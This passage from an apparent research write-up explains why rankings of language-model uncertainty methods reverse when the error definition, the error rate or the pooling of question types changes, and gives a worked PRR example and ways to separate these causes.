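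More accurate models would also make these tests harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 already makes few errors on the single-answer questions, and a stronger model would probably make fewer, so label errors would matter more. But a model that often asked for clarification would make results on the underspecified questions easier to interpret, because some of its responses to them would be right and others wrong. PRR would then depend less on recognising the question type.

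### Why rankings reverse

Changing which responses count as errors changes which pairs of responses an uncertainty method must rank correctly. In the six-answer example, moving the threshold alone reversed the ranking of two methods. The clarification rule has a larger effect because it makes nearly every response to one kind of question an error, even when the model's facts are correct.

The frequency of errors can reverse a ranking even if the methods separate right from wrong equally well. Suppose method V recognises half of the errors and can't tell the other half from right answers. Method W recognises half of the right answers and can't tell the other half from errors. Both have an AUROC of 0.75 however common errors are. Their PRRs, with the curve stopping at 75% rejected, are:

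| Share of answers that are right | Method V | Method W |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.44 |

A system that rejects many answers benefits more from a reliable group of answers when most answers are right, and more from removing as many errors as possible when most are wrong. Both situations occurred in the experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-32B answered 96% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly but solved only 17% of the programming problems.

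Pooling different kinds of question can lower a score even when a method works perfectly within each kind, as the example based on MACE showed. For the triplets, Goloburda and colleagues report PRR separately for questions with several valid answers, so the fall for Llama-3.3-70B can't come from mixing these with single-answer questions. That group still combines questions with two valid answers and questions with ten.

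Researchers could separate these causes using responses they already have. Marking the same responses under two rules isolates the effect of how an error is defined. Drawing samples with equal shares of right answers removes differences in error rate, and comparing only responses to the same kind of question removes the effect of pooling. If a reversal remains after these steps, it is much better evidence that one method suits that kind of question.
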